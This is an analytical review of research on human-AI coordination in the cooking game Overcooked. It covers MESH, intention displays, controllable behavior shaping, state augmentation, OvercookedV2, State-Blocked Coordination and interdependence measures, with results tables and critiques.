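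MESH has a separate policy for each strategy, trained with a human model fitted to the group that used that strategy. During a game, MESH gives more weight to the policies that best predict the person's recent moves, then takes the action with the most weighted support. This method assumes that partners do best when they follow the same strategy, but in simulations, pairs with different strategies sometimes did better than matching pairs.

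The human study compared MESH with an agent trained with one cloned partner, as in 2019. After exclusions, it had 125 participants from Prolific, who each played one 60-second round with each agent in each layout. The researchers registered their hypotheses beforehand and balanced the order of agents and layouts across participants. In the table, "MESH" marks a statistically clear advantage for MESH, and a dash means no clear difference.

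| Layout | Score | Concurrent activity | Agent idle time | Rated fluency | Preferred partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | MESH | MESH | MESH | MESH | – |
| Asymmetric Advantages | – | MESH | MESH | MESH | – |
| Coordination Ring | – | – | MESH | – | Older agent |
| Forced Coordination | MESH | MESH | MESH | MESH | MESH |
| Counter Circuit | – | MESH | MESH | – | – |

Forced Coordination is the only layout where all the measures agree. The test statistics imply that 86 people preferred MESH there and 39 preferred the older agent. In Cramped Room, people served more soup with MESH and rated the teamwork as more fluent, but had no clear preference for it. In Coordination Ring, 79 people preferred the older agent and 46 preferred MESH (p = .003), even though MESH spent less time idle and scored about as well.

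Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agents may have behaved too similarly for people to notice a difference. That could explain the three layouts without a preference, but not the one where people preferred the older agent. A busier agent may get in the way more often in a layout with a tight loop, but the study reports no collision counts that would test this. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player can cook alone, so more concurrent activity may only mean that the two cooks were working separately at the same time.

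The hypotheses also included functional delay, the measure most closely tied to handing over ingredients, but the results cover only idle time and concurrent activity.

### Showing people the agent's next moves

People can predict an agent that doesn't follow a rigid route if they can see where it intends to go. But a neural network that outputs one action at a time has no explicit plan to display. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a second network to predict the agent's behavior from outside in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*.

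They first recorded the agent playing with a copy of itself and with other agents at three levels of skill. They then trained the predictor, a transformer, on these recordings to forecast the agent's next few actions from the game so far. During play, the program drew the forecast in the kitchen as a trail of arrows and icons. If the agent was carrying an onion and the forecast was "right, right, up", the arrows might lead to a pot, and the person could leave that pot to the agent.

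If *H* is the history of the game, *s* the present state and *y*ᵢ the action the agent took *i* steps into the forecast, training maximizes the sum over the recordings of

Σᵢ log *F*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ | *H*, *s*),

where *F*ᵢ is the probability the predictor gave to that action. Each step has its own prediction, and none depends on the others. Suppose an agent reaches a pot by going up then left half the time, and left then up the other half. Both actions are equally likely at each step, so the display could show "up, up", a route the agent never takes. The researchers accepted this limitation because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

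The display was tested with a self-play agent and an FCP agent in five layouts. In the reported results, teams performed better with the display, and people had greater situational awareness, meaning a better sense of what was happening and what the agent would do next. The display doesn't change the agent's policy, so the benefit must start with how people respond to the information. This is more direct evidence for the value of predictability than the comparison between COLE and MEP, whose policies differ in many ways.

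The display may also change the game it forecasts. If a person sees an arrow and moves aside, the agent may end up in a different situation and not do what the arrow showed. The predictor was trained on games in which neither player could see a forecast.

### Letting people set what the agent does

Both MESH and the intention display leave the agent's behavior to its designers. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) let the person control some of that behavior. "Complementarity" usually means that a person and an AI achieve more together than either could alone. McDonald and Gonzalez argue that the term should also cover whether the partnership suits the person's preferences.

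Their training method, behavior shaping, gives an agent personal rewards or penalties for three actions: delivering a dish, putting an onion in a pot, and plating a soup. The agent's reward at each timestep is

*r*′ = *r* + *ω*₁*d* + *ω*₂*o* + *ω*₃*p*,

where *r* is the team's reward, which is 1 for each dish delivered, and *d*, *o* and *p* equal 1 when this agent performs the corresponding action and 0 otherwise. The program draws new weights *ω* from a standard normal distribution at the start of every episode, and the agent receives its own weights as part of its input. One network therefore learns to behave in many ways, depending on the weights.

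For example, suppose the weights for plating and delivering are both −1. If the agent plates and delivers a soup, it loses 1 for each job and gains 1 from the team reward, for a total of −1. If its partner does both jobs, the agent gains 1, so it learns to leave those jobs to its partner. HSP uses similar private rewards to create training partners, whereas behavior shaping uses them to train the agent that people play with.

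#### The first experiment: no controls

McDonald and Gonzalez first checked whether the agent was a good partner without any controls by setting all its weights to zero and comparing it with a self-play agent. Their 59 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, played 45-second rounds with both agents and chose the one they preferred. Each person made two comparisons in each of the five layouts, with the agents in random order.

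The behavior-shaping agent scored significantly higher in every layout except Forced Coordination, and most people preferred it in those four layouts. In Forced Coordination, only the cook with the pots can perform the three rewarded actions, so changing their reward weights did little to vary the behavior of the other cook, whose role people later took.

People's preferences closely matched the scores here, so asking which agent they preferred added little information. The second experiment used one trained policy throughout and varied what people could see and control.

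#### The second experiment: control over the partner

McDonald and Gonzalez recruited another 116 people on Mechanical Turk and paid them a bonus for each dish. There were two settings, one for onions and one that combined plating with delivery. Each could be "Discourage" (−1), "Neutral" (0) or "Encourage" (+1). Participants played with three versions of the agent:

- With the controllable partner, they chose the settings before each round and could see them during play.
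- With the fixed partner, they could see the settings but not change them. The program had chosen them at random.
- With the hidden partner, the program also chose the settings at random, but people could not see them.

In the fixed and hidden conditions, the program never discouraged both kinds of work at once. Each person played in two layouts. In each layout, they played three rounds with each version, then a tenth with the version they preferred. After every round, they rated how enjoyable, predictable and effective the partner was. The researchers converted the answers to a 21-step scale and used a regression to adjust for the score, the settings and the layout. The table shows how much each change raised the average rating compared with the hidden partner. The last column gives the estimated effect of scoring one more point, which in these experiments means one more dish.

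| Rating | Seeing fixed settings | Choosing the settings | One more dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 1.76 | 2.09 | 0.90 |
| Effective | 0.39 (not significant) | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Enjoyable | 0.18 (not significant) | 1.39 | 1.23 |

People found the partner more predictable when they could see its settings, but not clearly more enjoyable. Choosing the settings did make the partner more enjoyable, by about as much as delivering one more dish. The score also had a strong effect, which supports the suspicion that people like an agent partly because the team is doing well. Choosing the settings still made a difference after adjusting for score.

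A second regression compared only the controllable and fixed partners and took into account whether people thought the agent had obeyed its settings. Predictability was almost the same for both (a difference of 0.01), but the controllable partner still scored higher on effectiveness (0.94) and enjoyment (0.83). Each extra step on the obedience scale went with a rise in enjoyment of 0.73 for the controllable partner, whose settings people had chosen themselves, and 0.57 for the fixed one. However, participants also rated the obedience, and those who enjoyed a round may have been more willing to say that the agent had obeyed.

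Each rating comes from a single question, and the comparison between conditions is slightly uneven because the fixed partner could have settings that made little sense for the layout. In Forced Coordination, for example, the person could not reach the pots, so a partner whose settings discouraged using onions might leave the pots empty. The regression adjusts for such differences only approximately. A fairer test would give some people a fixed partner with settings that another participant had chosen.

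#### What people did with the controls

Because the researchers adjusted for score, the ratings don't show whether control helped people deliver more soup. Some evidence comes from the settings people chose for the final round, which McDonald and Gonzalez compared with the average score for every combination of settings.

In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Asymmetric Advantages, people tended to encourage one kind of work and discourage the other, even though other combinations scored as well or better. In Counter Circuit, some encouraged only onions and others encouraged everything, but neither was the best choice. In Forced Coordination, nearly everyone encouraged everything, which makes sense because the agent had to do every job the settings covered.

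McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people accepted lower scores in exchange for a more predictable partner, since an agent with one job is easier to anticipate than one that might do any task. This fits the results, but participants had tried the controls in only three rounds per layout and may not have known which settings scored best. They may also have given each cook a job because it is an obvious way to divide work. To show that people were trading score for predictability, researchers would have to tell them the expected score for each combination of settings before they chose.

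### Choices that affect the next game

In the tenth round, most people were likely to choose the controllable partner in every layout, according to a model that adjusted for their earlier scores. This is stronger evidence of a preference than a rating, because they had to play with the partner they chose and their bonus depended on the result. They may have chosen it partly because they could pick better settings than the random ones they had been given.

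In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) studied people playing Coins, a game about collecting colored coins in which self-interest conflicts with the common good. In one experiment, 301 participants each played a round with one agent, rated how warm and competent it seemed, and then chose whether to play a second paid round with the same agent or alone. Their ratings predicted this choice better than their scores in the game did.

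The Overcooked studies asked people to choose between AI partners but did not offer playing alone as an option. People might therefore prefer an agent only because the other one was worse. In layouts where one cook can make soup alone, researchers could add that option to find out whether people want an agent's help at all.

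## Missing experience or clashing conventions: the 2025 diagnosis

People who played with self-play agents complained that the agents blocked them or stood around. An agent may stand still because it is waiting for its partner to follow a convention, such as using only the top pot. It then needs to recognize and adopt other conventions. Or it may have no useful response because the situation never came up in training, in which case it needs training on a wider range of situations.

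Gessler and colleagues investigated which problem causes the failures in Overcooked. They had tried the agents that Carroll and colleagues put online, including the one trained with a human model. Even in Cramped Room, the agents made little progress once a person had left dishes on several counters. The agents stood in corners, or kept putting an onion down and picking it up again. Stray dishes don't change how to make soup, so a clash of conventions is an unlikely explanation.

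The researchers suspected poor state coverage, meaning that training had exposed the agent to too few of the situations possible at test time. A self-play agent and its copy may move through the kitchen in the same few ways for millions of timesteps, so a partner with slightly different timing can put the agent in a situation it never met in training.

### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues first built a small game in which conventions cannot matter. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of *N* buttons. Bob sees which of 2*N* light bulbs comes on and guesses the animal. Both gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong.

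With the buttons and bulbs numbered from zero, pressing button *a* lights bulb number

2*a* + *b*,

where *b* is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. An even number therefore always means a cat and an odd number a dog, whichever button Alice presses. Bob can answer correctly every time without agreeing on anything with her.

Suppose there are four buttons and eight bulbs, and Alice settles on button 2 during training. Bob then sees only bulbs 4 and 5, and learns to answer "cat" to one and "dog" to the other. A new Alice presses button 0, which lights bulb 0 or bulb 1. Bob has never responded to either bulb, so he may guess wrong even though the lit bulb is enough to determine the answer.

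The researchers trained ten pairs in self-play and then swapped the partners. The agents did well with their training partners but failed with new ones. The researchers also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, so that he saw every bulb. This Bob scored perfectly with all the Alices. A large self-play/cross-play gap can therefore appear in a game with no conflict of conventions. The researchers separately tested whether this explains the gap in Overcooked, using the five original kitchens.

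### Starting practice in the middle of other agents' games

If agents fail because they lack experience, giving them that experience should help, even if they never practise with a new partner. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents per layout with a method they call state augmentation:

1. The agents play some games in every possible pairing.
2. The program saves every tenth state from these games in a shared pool. A state records where both cooks are, what they are holding, and what is in the pots and on the counters.
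3. Each agent trains in self-play, but each episode starts from a state drawn at random from the pool.
4. The agents play each other again to fill a new pool. The whole process runs ten times.

If *J*_s(π, π) is the score an agent expects with its copy when the game starts in state *s*, ordinary self-play tries to increase this score for the kitchen's usual starting state. State augmentation tries to increase the average over the pool *B*,

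(1/|*B*|) Σ_{s∈B} *J*_s(π, π).

For example, an agent that circles Coordination Ring clockwise may meet a counterclockwise agent head-on while both are holding onions. This rarely happens when the clockwise agent plays with a copy of itself. After the program saves the state, the agent can start a practice game there and learn how to get out of the jam. It still practises only with its copy, not with the counterclockwise agent.

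The researchers gave these agents the same total amount of training as ten ordinary self-play agents. They then tested every pairing within each group.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play: own copy / cross-play | Gap | State augmentation: own copy / cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 2 | 259 / 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 0 | 277 / 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 118 | 269 / 198 | 71 |
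| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 61 | 200 / 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 104 | 184 / 140 | 44 |

Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages had almost no gap to begin with, probably because they have few high-scoring strategies. In the other three layouts, some pairs of ordinary self-play agents delivered almost nothing, but with state augmentation, no pair failed completely.

The gaps understate the improvement in Coordination Ring, where the average cross-play score more than doubled. The gap stayed large partly because the agents also scored higher with their own copies. Some found a faster routine that earned about 300 points. A slower partner would hold such an agent back even if their conventions were compatible, so part of the remaining gap may reflect differences in skill.

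### How far the diagnosis reaches

Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage causes most of the gap, and that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The results support this more strongly in some layouts than in others. State augmentation removed 87% of the gap in Forced Coordination, 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring. In the last two, agents still lost about a quarter of their score when paired with a separately trained agent instead of a copy of themselves. Their claim that state augmentation nearly closes the gap in all layouts is too strong.

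The source of the saved states also complicates the result. They came from games among the same ten agents that later served as test partners, so each agent practised in almost exactly the situations that the test would produce. This is reasonable for finding the cause of a failure, but the training runs were therefore not independent of each other, and the narrower definition of zero-shot coordination requires that they be.

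The shared pool may even have made the agents' conventions more alike. If most games in Coordination Ring happened to go clockwise, the pool would contain many states with cooks halfway through a clockwise trip, and all ten agents would have a reason to continue in that direction. Gessler and colleagues point out that no two agents trained together, so partners couldn't have worked out a convention between them, but all ten could still have learned the same habit from the same starting states. Testing the augmented agents with partners from outside the group would help separate the two explanations.

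Knott and colleagues had tried a similar idea, using starting states from games between people, with mixed results. They had warned that a person playing with an agent might reach different states than two people would, in which case the agent would be preparing for the wrong ones. Gessler and colleagues avoided this problem by taking states from the pairings they wanted to test. This is harder to do with people because it requires recorded games between people and the agent in training.

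The effect of training details on the gap is especially clear in Forced Coordination. Self-play agents trained by Gessler and colleagues averaged 138 points there in cross-play, while those trained by Kang and colleagues averaged 10, although both sets of agents did equally well with their own copies. Both teams used versions of the game from the JaxMARL software library.

One possible reason is that Gessler and colleagues gave their agents a bonus for varied actions four times as large. An agent that acts more randomly in training visits more states, so this would fit their diagnosis. But the agents also differed in training length and memory, and neither paper tests which difference mattered.

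The 2025 experiment supports the rival explanation from 2019, but the planner's failures in the 2019 study are still evidence against that explanation. The experiment also didn't involve people, who may be slow, inactive or still learning the game.

Gessler and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the original game was a challenging test of ad hoc teamwork, in which partners vary more widely in skill and strategy. Their verdict therefore applies to the narrower definition of zero-shot coordination. It doesn't overturn the results of studies with people, but it does change how to interpret them. An agent that scores higher than another when paired with people may have learned to recognize their conventions, or it may only have encountered more of the game's possible situations in training.

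*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* gives another reason to doubt the five original kitchens. They have only onions and a single recipe, so an agent never has to work out what its partner is cooking. The paper argues that this leaves only spatial uncertainty, which is a slight overstatement, since players in these kitchens can also disagree about who does which job. Its experiments use a version of Counter Circuit with three recipes that all mix onions and tomatoes, so an agent has to infer the recipe from the contents of the pot and the dispenser its partner visits.

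### Hidden recipes in OvercookedV2

In the original game, both players see everything. Each can use the present state to work out all the best joint plans and then carry out its part of one. The pair fails only if the two players choose plans that conflict immediately. Gessler and colleagues wanted a game in which one player knows something the other needs, so they built OvercookedV2 with three main changes:

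- Each player sees only the nearby squares. In the experiments the view extended two squares in every direction.
- The kitchen has several ingredients, and a display shows which recipe the players should cook. Only a player near the display can see it.
- The players can start in random positions, facing random directions.

Without the random elements, the limited view would not matter. If every episode began the same way and nothing varied, two agents could memorize a fixed list of moves and never need to look at the kitchen.

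In the experiments, a correct soup earned 20 points and a wrong one lost 20. The penalty kept a cook that couldn't see the recipe from gaining points by ignoring its partner and alternating between the two possible soups, since that strategy now averaged zero. The program also picked a new recipe after each delivery, so a cook couldn't rely on one correct guess for the whole episode.

The researchers designed three classes of layout, each with a simple and a harder version:

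- **Grounded Coordination.** One player sees the recipe and the other cooks. The informed player can press a button that shows the recipe to the cook, but this costs points. It can also signal for free, for instance by leaving an ingredient on a counter, but the signal is useless unless the cook knows the code.
- **Test-Time Protocol Formation.** The layout has no such button. The players learn whether each delivery was correct and have to use this feedback to agree on a code during the game.
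- **Demo Cook.** The players get neither the button nor the feedback. The informed player can show what the recipe is by putting the right ingredient in the pot, and the other player has to draw the right conclusion.

The button gives "grounded" information, which is true whatever the informed player means by pressing it. Self-play gives agents a reason to avoid the button, because an agent and its copy can invent a code that carries no penalty. A stranger would understand the button but won't know that code.

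### Why a fixed code fails

Suppose one player knows whether the recipe is A or B and can signal it by leaving an onion on the left or right counter. "Left" can mean A and "right" B, or the reverse. The two codes work equally well, so separately trained agents have no reason to prefer the same one.

If each agent picks a code at random and keeps it, half of all pairs will match. A matching pair that makes *n* soups earns 20*n* points, and a mismatched pair loses 20*n*. The average is

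½ · 20*n* − ½ · 20*n* = 0.

A cook who reverses the code after a wrong delivery loses only the first soup in a mismatched pair. The average becomes

½ · 20*n* + ½ · [−20 + 20(*n* − 1)] = 20(*n* − 1).

With eight soups, this cook averages 140 points instead of zero. The agent's network can stay fixed during the game, but it needs a memory and must have learned to use the feedback. The informed player must also keep to its own code, because if both players reverse their codes after the first mistake, they are mismatched again.

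Self-play gives an agent little reason to learn any of this. The agent and its copy soon share the same conventions, so they rarely make wrong deliveries and have few mistakes to repair.

### Scores in the new kitchens

Gessler and colleagues compared four methods with ten training runs each. Two were ordinary self-play and state augmentation, and another was FCP, with eight self-play agents saved at three stages as its partners. The fourth was Other-Play, which discourages arbitrary codes by giving the two players different labels for the same things. One player may see an onion where the other sees broccoli. If φ₁ and φ₂ are randomly chosen relabelings, Other-Play looks for the policy that maximizes

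E[ *J*(φ₁(π), φ₂(π)) ].

Codes such as "an onion on the counter means onion soup" and "an onion on the counter means broccoli soup" still work, because relabeling swaps the ingredients in both the signal and the recipe. A code that treats onions differently from broccoli fails when the players' labels differ. Other-Play therefore removes some arbitrary codes but doesn't choose among those that remain. Its designers also have to know in advance which labels can safely be swapped.

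The table shows average cross-play scores.

| Layout | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-Play | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol Simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol Wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

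Self-play agents could do all these tasks with their own copies. In Grounded Coordination Simple, for example, they scored 154 with their copies but averaged −55 with other self-play agents, which means they delivered more wrong soups than right ones. In recordings, agents signaled by placing an ingredient on the middle counter, but an unfamiliar partner then stood still or kept delivering the wrong soup.

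FCP had the highest cross-play score in the first four layouts, but it scored low with every partner. In Grounded Coordination Simple, it scored only 64 with a copy of itself. Gessler and colleagues suggest it might do better with a larger population, and that playing with a copy may be unfamiliar to an agent trained only with frozen partners.

State augmentation left the average below zero in all four Grounded Coordination and Test-Time Protocol layouts, which is good evidence that those layouts test more than state coverage. In Demo Cook Simple, however, it raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112, while agents paired with copies of themselves still scored about 170. That closed more than half the gap between the two scores, a larger share than in Coordination Ring. Missing experience therefore still causes much of the difficulty in at least one of the new kitchens.

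The researchers built an interface for people to play OvercookedV2 but did not test the agents with human partners. Someone who sees a partner put broccoli in the pot would probably guess the recipe, so Demo Cook in particular may be easier with human partners.

### A different view of the same kitchen

The 2025 scores also depend on how an agent observes the kitchen. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) retrained several kinds of agent for Demo Cook Simple. Other-Play averaged 117 points in cross-play, compared with 47 in the original experiment.

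Benintendi and colleagues attribute the gain to a change in the agents' observations. Gessler and colleagues had placed each agent's limited view inside a map of the whole kitchen and filled the hidden squares with zeros. The new version shows only the nearby squares, centered on the agent. Agents given the full map developed extra conventions tied to particular positions, which swapping the ingredient labels did not prevent. With the new view, even plain self-play agents averaged 104 in cross-play.

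This makes it harder to separate missing experience from clashing conventions. An agent whose rule is tied to one square is following a convention, but it also fails to recognize the same situation a few squares away.

Benintendi and colleagues' own method, MATE, adds a signal about the partner's attention to Other-Play. Each agent's network has an attention map, which shows how strongly it uses each part of the image. At every timestep, the agent also receives its partner's previous map, limited to squares it can see. Training rewards the agent for attending to the objects its partner will attend to next, such as the pot or an ingredient the partner is carrying. The idea comes from the way people follow each other's gaze.

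MATE averaged 132 in cross-play and 143 with a copy of itself. It leads Other-Play by about 15 points, but the standard error for Other-Play alone is 11, so the lead could be due to chance. A person has no attention map to send to the agent, and the researchers tested MATE only with AI partners. They also tested only one of the six hidden-recipe layouts, so the result doesn't show whether MATE can agree on a code during play.

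### State blocking

State augmentation changes where practice games begin, but the agent's partner is still a copy of itself. Kang and colleagues widen the agent's experience by changing how its partners behave. Their method, State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), trains partners to avoid certain states while still delivering soup. A partner that would normally walk clockwise past the pots may have to take another route. The agent then encounters a new convention and the situations it creates.

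The blocked partner receives a penalty that grows as it gets closer to a blocked state *s̃*:

*r*′ = *r* − α Σ 1 / (‖*s*′ − *s̃*‖ + ε),

where *r* is the ordinary reward, *s*′ is the state the players have just reached, and the sum covers all the blocked states. The number α sets the strength of the penalty, and ε prevents division by zero. In Overcooked, a neural network turns each state into a list of features, and the distance is measured between those lists. Nothing physically blocks the partner, so the researchers don't need to redesign the kitchen.

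Blocking some states would make a partner useless. A cook that stays away from any situation in which it picks up a dish cannot serve soup. SBC therefore estimates how much each block would reduce the partner's expected return, Δ*V*, and chooses states with probability

*P*(*s̃*) ∝ exp(−β Δ*V*(*s̃*)).

At the start of training β is 0, so every state is equally likely. As β rises to 1, blocks that reduce return more become rarer. When β reaches 1, a state whose block reduces return by 3 units is about one-twelfth as likely to come up as one whose block reduces it by 0.5.

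A single network plays all the blocked partners and receives the blocked states as part of its input. The final agent trains with this network about half the time and with copies of itself the rest. It maximizes the ordinary reward and gets no information about which states its partner is avoiding. Both networks learn at the same time, so SBC doesn't need to train a separate population first.

### Results with other agents

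The table gives average cross-play scores from Kang and colleagues' experiments. E3T is an earlier method that mixes random actions into the partner's play and trains the agent to predict its partner's next action.

| Layout | Self-play | FCP | E3T | SBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 165 | 256 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 499 | 479 | 226 | 493 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 98 | 316 |
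| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 105 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 38 | 168 |

SBC leads in every layout except Asymmetric Advantages, where self-play is slightly ahead. In Counter Circuit, SBC's agent scored 246 with a copy of itself, so it still had a gap of 78 points. FCP had a gap of only 4 points, but scored much lower with both kinds of partner. SBC also had the highest average with agents trained by other methods, a broader test than Gessler and colleagues gave their augmented agents.

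SBC borrows random actions and action prediction from E3T, so Kang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without blocked partners, the average over the five layouts fell from 279 to 126, and the scores matched E3T's in every layout. The blocked partners therefore account for most of the gain over E3T. Without copies of itself as partners, the agent averaged 145. They describe the effect of action prediction as small, but removing it lowered the average to 226 and the score in Coordination Ring from 316 to 193.

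A second game isolates the choice between conventions more clearly. Four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must cover four goals, which they can divide in 24 ways. Self-play agents averaged 990 points with their own copies and 77 in cross-play, while SBC agents averaged 982 and 957. The agents can see one another throughout, so an SBC agent can respond when another agent heads for the same goal.

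The comparison favors SBC in some ways. Kang and colleagues chose the penalty strength and the number of blocked states separately for each layout, based on cross-play experiments. Some baselines also seem poorly trained. In Asymmetric Advantages, MEP averaged only 40 points when paired with a copy of itself, while self-play reached 500. In the HSP study, MEP did about as well as the other methods when paired with people in that layout.

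### Results with proxies and people

The tests with human proxies and people matter more, because the researchers had tuned SBC on games between agents. The proxy came from the 2019 recordings, and the 40 participants didn't know which method they were playing with. Kang and colleagues divided each score by the score a self-play agent earns with a copy of itself in the same layout. SBC ranked first in all five layouts with both the proxy and people, and the researchers report p < .001 for the human results. The other methods did well only in some layouts.

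SBC also had the fewest collisions per delivery, where a collision is an attempt to move that the other player blocked. This rate falls when a pair delivers more soup, even if the number of collisions stays the same. Since SBC had the highest scores, its low rate could come partly from faster cooking. Participants rated SBC highest for coordinating well as a team, but the scores may have influenced those ratings too.

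Kang and colleagues say that, in the recordings of agents working with people, SBC passed and received items much more often than earlier methods. In their counts, SBC received the most items, at 2.2 per episode compared with 1.9 for MEP, the next highest. But it passed only 1.4 per episode, about the same as GAMMA and slightly fewer than FCP.

In one Counter Circuit game, a person put an ingredient on the central table for a self-play agent, which ignored it and then collided with the person. In the same situation, the SBC agent picked up the ingredient and later delivered the soup.

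## How much the kitchens require teamwork

When a person in Counter Circuit leaves an onion on the central table, the pair may lose very little if the agent ignores it, because both players can still carry their own onions round to the pots and serve soup. In Forced Coordination, the pair earns nothing until one player picks up what the other has put down. The same score can therefore be stronger evidence of teamwork in Forced Coordination than in Counter Circuit.

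### Three demands on a pair of cooks

Overcooked kitchens place up to three demands on a pair of players: staying out of each other's way, dividing work that either could do alone, and combining work that neither can finish alone. If one player can deliver a soup while the other stands in a corner, blocking nothing, the kitchen allows teamwork but doesn't require it.

| Layout | Can the players block each other? | Can one cook serve soup alone? | Main demand |
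|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Yes | Yes | Staying out of the way |
| Coordination Ring | Yes | Yes | Staying out of the way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | No | Yes | Dividing the work |
| Counter Circuit | Yes | Yes | Dividing the work |
| Forced Coordination | No | No | Combining work that neither can finish alone |

Of the original layouts, only Forced Coordination requires both players. *DUOCOOK* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) compares several cooking benchmarks and also counts just one original layout where players must hand items over.

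This classification depends on whether one cook can make any soup alone. Kitchens where one cook can do so may still require teamwork for the highest scores, as Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages do. But two cooks who ignore each other in Asymmetric Advantages can still serve about twice as much as one, which may help explain why Gessler and colleagues found no gap between self-play and cross-play there.

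### Counting the help that players use

*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) measures teamwork by interdependence, or how much one player's progress depends on what the other does. The study appeared in 2026 at AAAI, a large AI conference.

They first translate the recording of a game into STRIPS, a notation for planning problems that dates from 1971. Each state becomes a list of facts, such as "the counter is empty" or "the soup is ready", and each action *a* has three lists of its own:

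- pre(*a*) contains the facts that must be true before the player can act.
- add(*a*) contains the facts that the action makes true.
- del(*a*) contains the facts that the action makes false.

Suppose player *j* takes action *a*ⱼ, and player *i* later takes action *a*ᵢ. The two actions are interdependent if

add(*a*ⱼ) ⊆ pre(*a*ᵢ),

which means that *j*'s action supplied something *i*'s action needed.

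Here is how the measure treats an onion in Counter Circuit, with invented timesteps:

1. At timestep 50, a person puts an onion on the central table. This adds the fact "onion on counter".
2. At timestep 58, the agent picks the onion up. It could not have done so unless "onion on counter" was true, so the two actions form an interdependent pair, with the person as giver and the agent as receiver.
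3. The agent puts the onion in a pot, and one of the players later serves the soup. The onion has contributed to the goal.
4. The person never gets the onion back in the same state, and the agent had not held it before. The players have therefore not just passed it back and forth.

Biswas and colleagues call an interaction constructive if it meets the conditions in steps 3 and 4. If the agent had picked up the onion and abandoned it on another counter, the interaction would be non-constructive. If the agent had never touched it, the person would have made an offer that the agent did not accept.

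### How often agents accepted help from people

For the human study, Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 people at their university, five for a pilot and 31 for the final study. Almost two-thirds were unfamiliar with *Overcooked*. Participants played 16 one-minute rounds in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination, with agents trained by FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE. The table gives averages per round and the percentage of people's offers that the agents left unused.

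| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive interactions | Offers unused | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive interactions | Offers unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Counter Circuit, the agents accepted between 2% and 30% of offers, compared with about 60% in Forced Coordination. Biswas and colleagues attribute the low rates to training. An agent that can already earn points alone has little reason to explore handoffs, which help only if its partner cooperates.

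The percentages probably overstate how often the agents turned down help. The measure counts an onion on a counter as an offer because the partner could use it, but a person may put an onion down just to free their hands for a dish. Even in Forced Coordination, where the pair can't cook anything without handoffs, almost 40% of offers went unused. Some were probably surplus onions or items still on the counter when time ran out. The difference between the two kitchens is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

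It is less clear how often the agents offered help themselves. The paper says people started 52% to 67% of the interactions in Counter Circuit, depending on the agent, which would mean the agents started the other third to half. But the paper's notation suggests that these may be percentages of everything the person did, in which case they don't measure the agents' offers.

### Interdependence, score and ratings

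Constructive interactions and score rose together in Forced Coordination (*r* = 0.81) but had only a weak relationship in Counter Circuit (*r* = 0.19).

The map accounts for much of the correlation in Forced Coordination. Each soup earns 20 points and requires three onions and a dish to cross the counter, so every 20 points should come with four handoffs. COLE's average of 57 points is about 2.8 soups, which would take 11.4 handoffs, and this matches the table. The other agents' averages fit almost as well. The measure therefore adds little information beyond the score in this kitchen.

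In Counter Circuit, agents can earn the same score with very different levels of interdependence. When playing with copies of themselves, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE had 10.2 constructive interactions and HSP had 1.8. Biswas and colleagues also cite the results with human partners as evidence that agents earn high rewards with little cooperation, but this is less convincing because people served an average of only one to four soups with these agents.

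The totals also depend on how much a pair cooks. COLE's pairs had the most constructive interactions in Counter Circuit, at about 0.5 per soup. FCP's pairs scored less than a third as much but had about 0.9 per soup, so a count per soup would have ranked FCP above COLE.

Participants' impressions were more favorable than the counts. After each round, they rated six statements on a five-point scale, where 3 was neutral. In Counter Circuit, "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" averaged 3.33, and "My partner attempted to work with me" averaged 3.31. Both averages were significantly above neutral, but the test treated 169 rounds as independent, even though the same people played several of them. Participants found their partners more responsive in Forced Coordination than in Counter Circuit (*p* = .035, based on 24 people).

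Biswas and colleagues conclude that people can feel they are cooperating when their actions show little sign of it. But people may have noticed help that the measure doesn't count. The researchers wanted to know whether rounds with many constructive interactions also felt like good teamwork, but they report no correlation between the ratings and the measure, and the average ratings can't answer the question.

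### A partner that always passes onions

People vary in how much they want to cooperate, so Biswas and colleagues also paired the agents with a scripted cook in Counter Circuit. This cook kept putting onions on the central table, and the agent's best response was to move them into a pot and serve the soup.

Over 50 runs, COLE averaged 36 points and 0.6 constructive interactions, compared with 4.4 interactions when both players followed the plan. MEP averaged 43 points and 0.8 interactions, compared with 6.6 interactions when both players followed the plan. HSP and FCP accepted none of the onions and scored zero.

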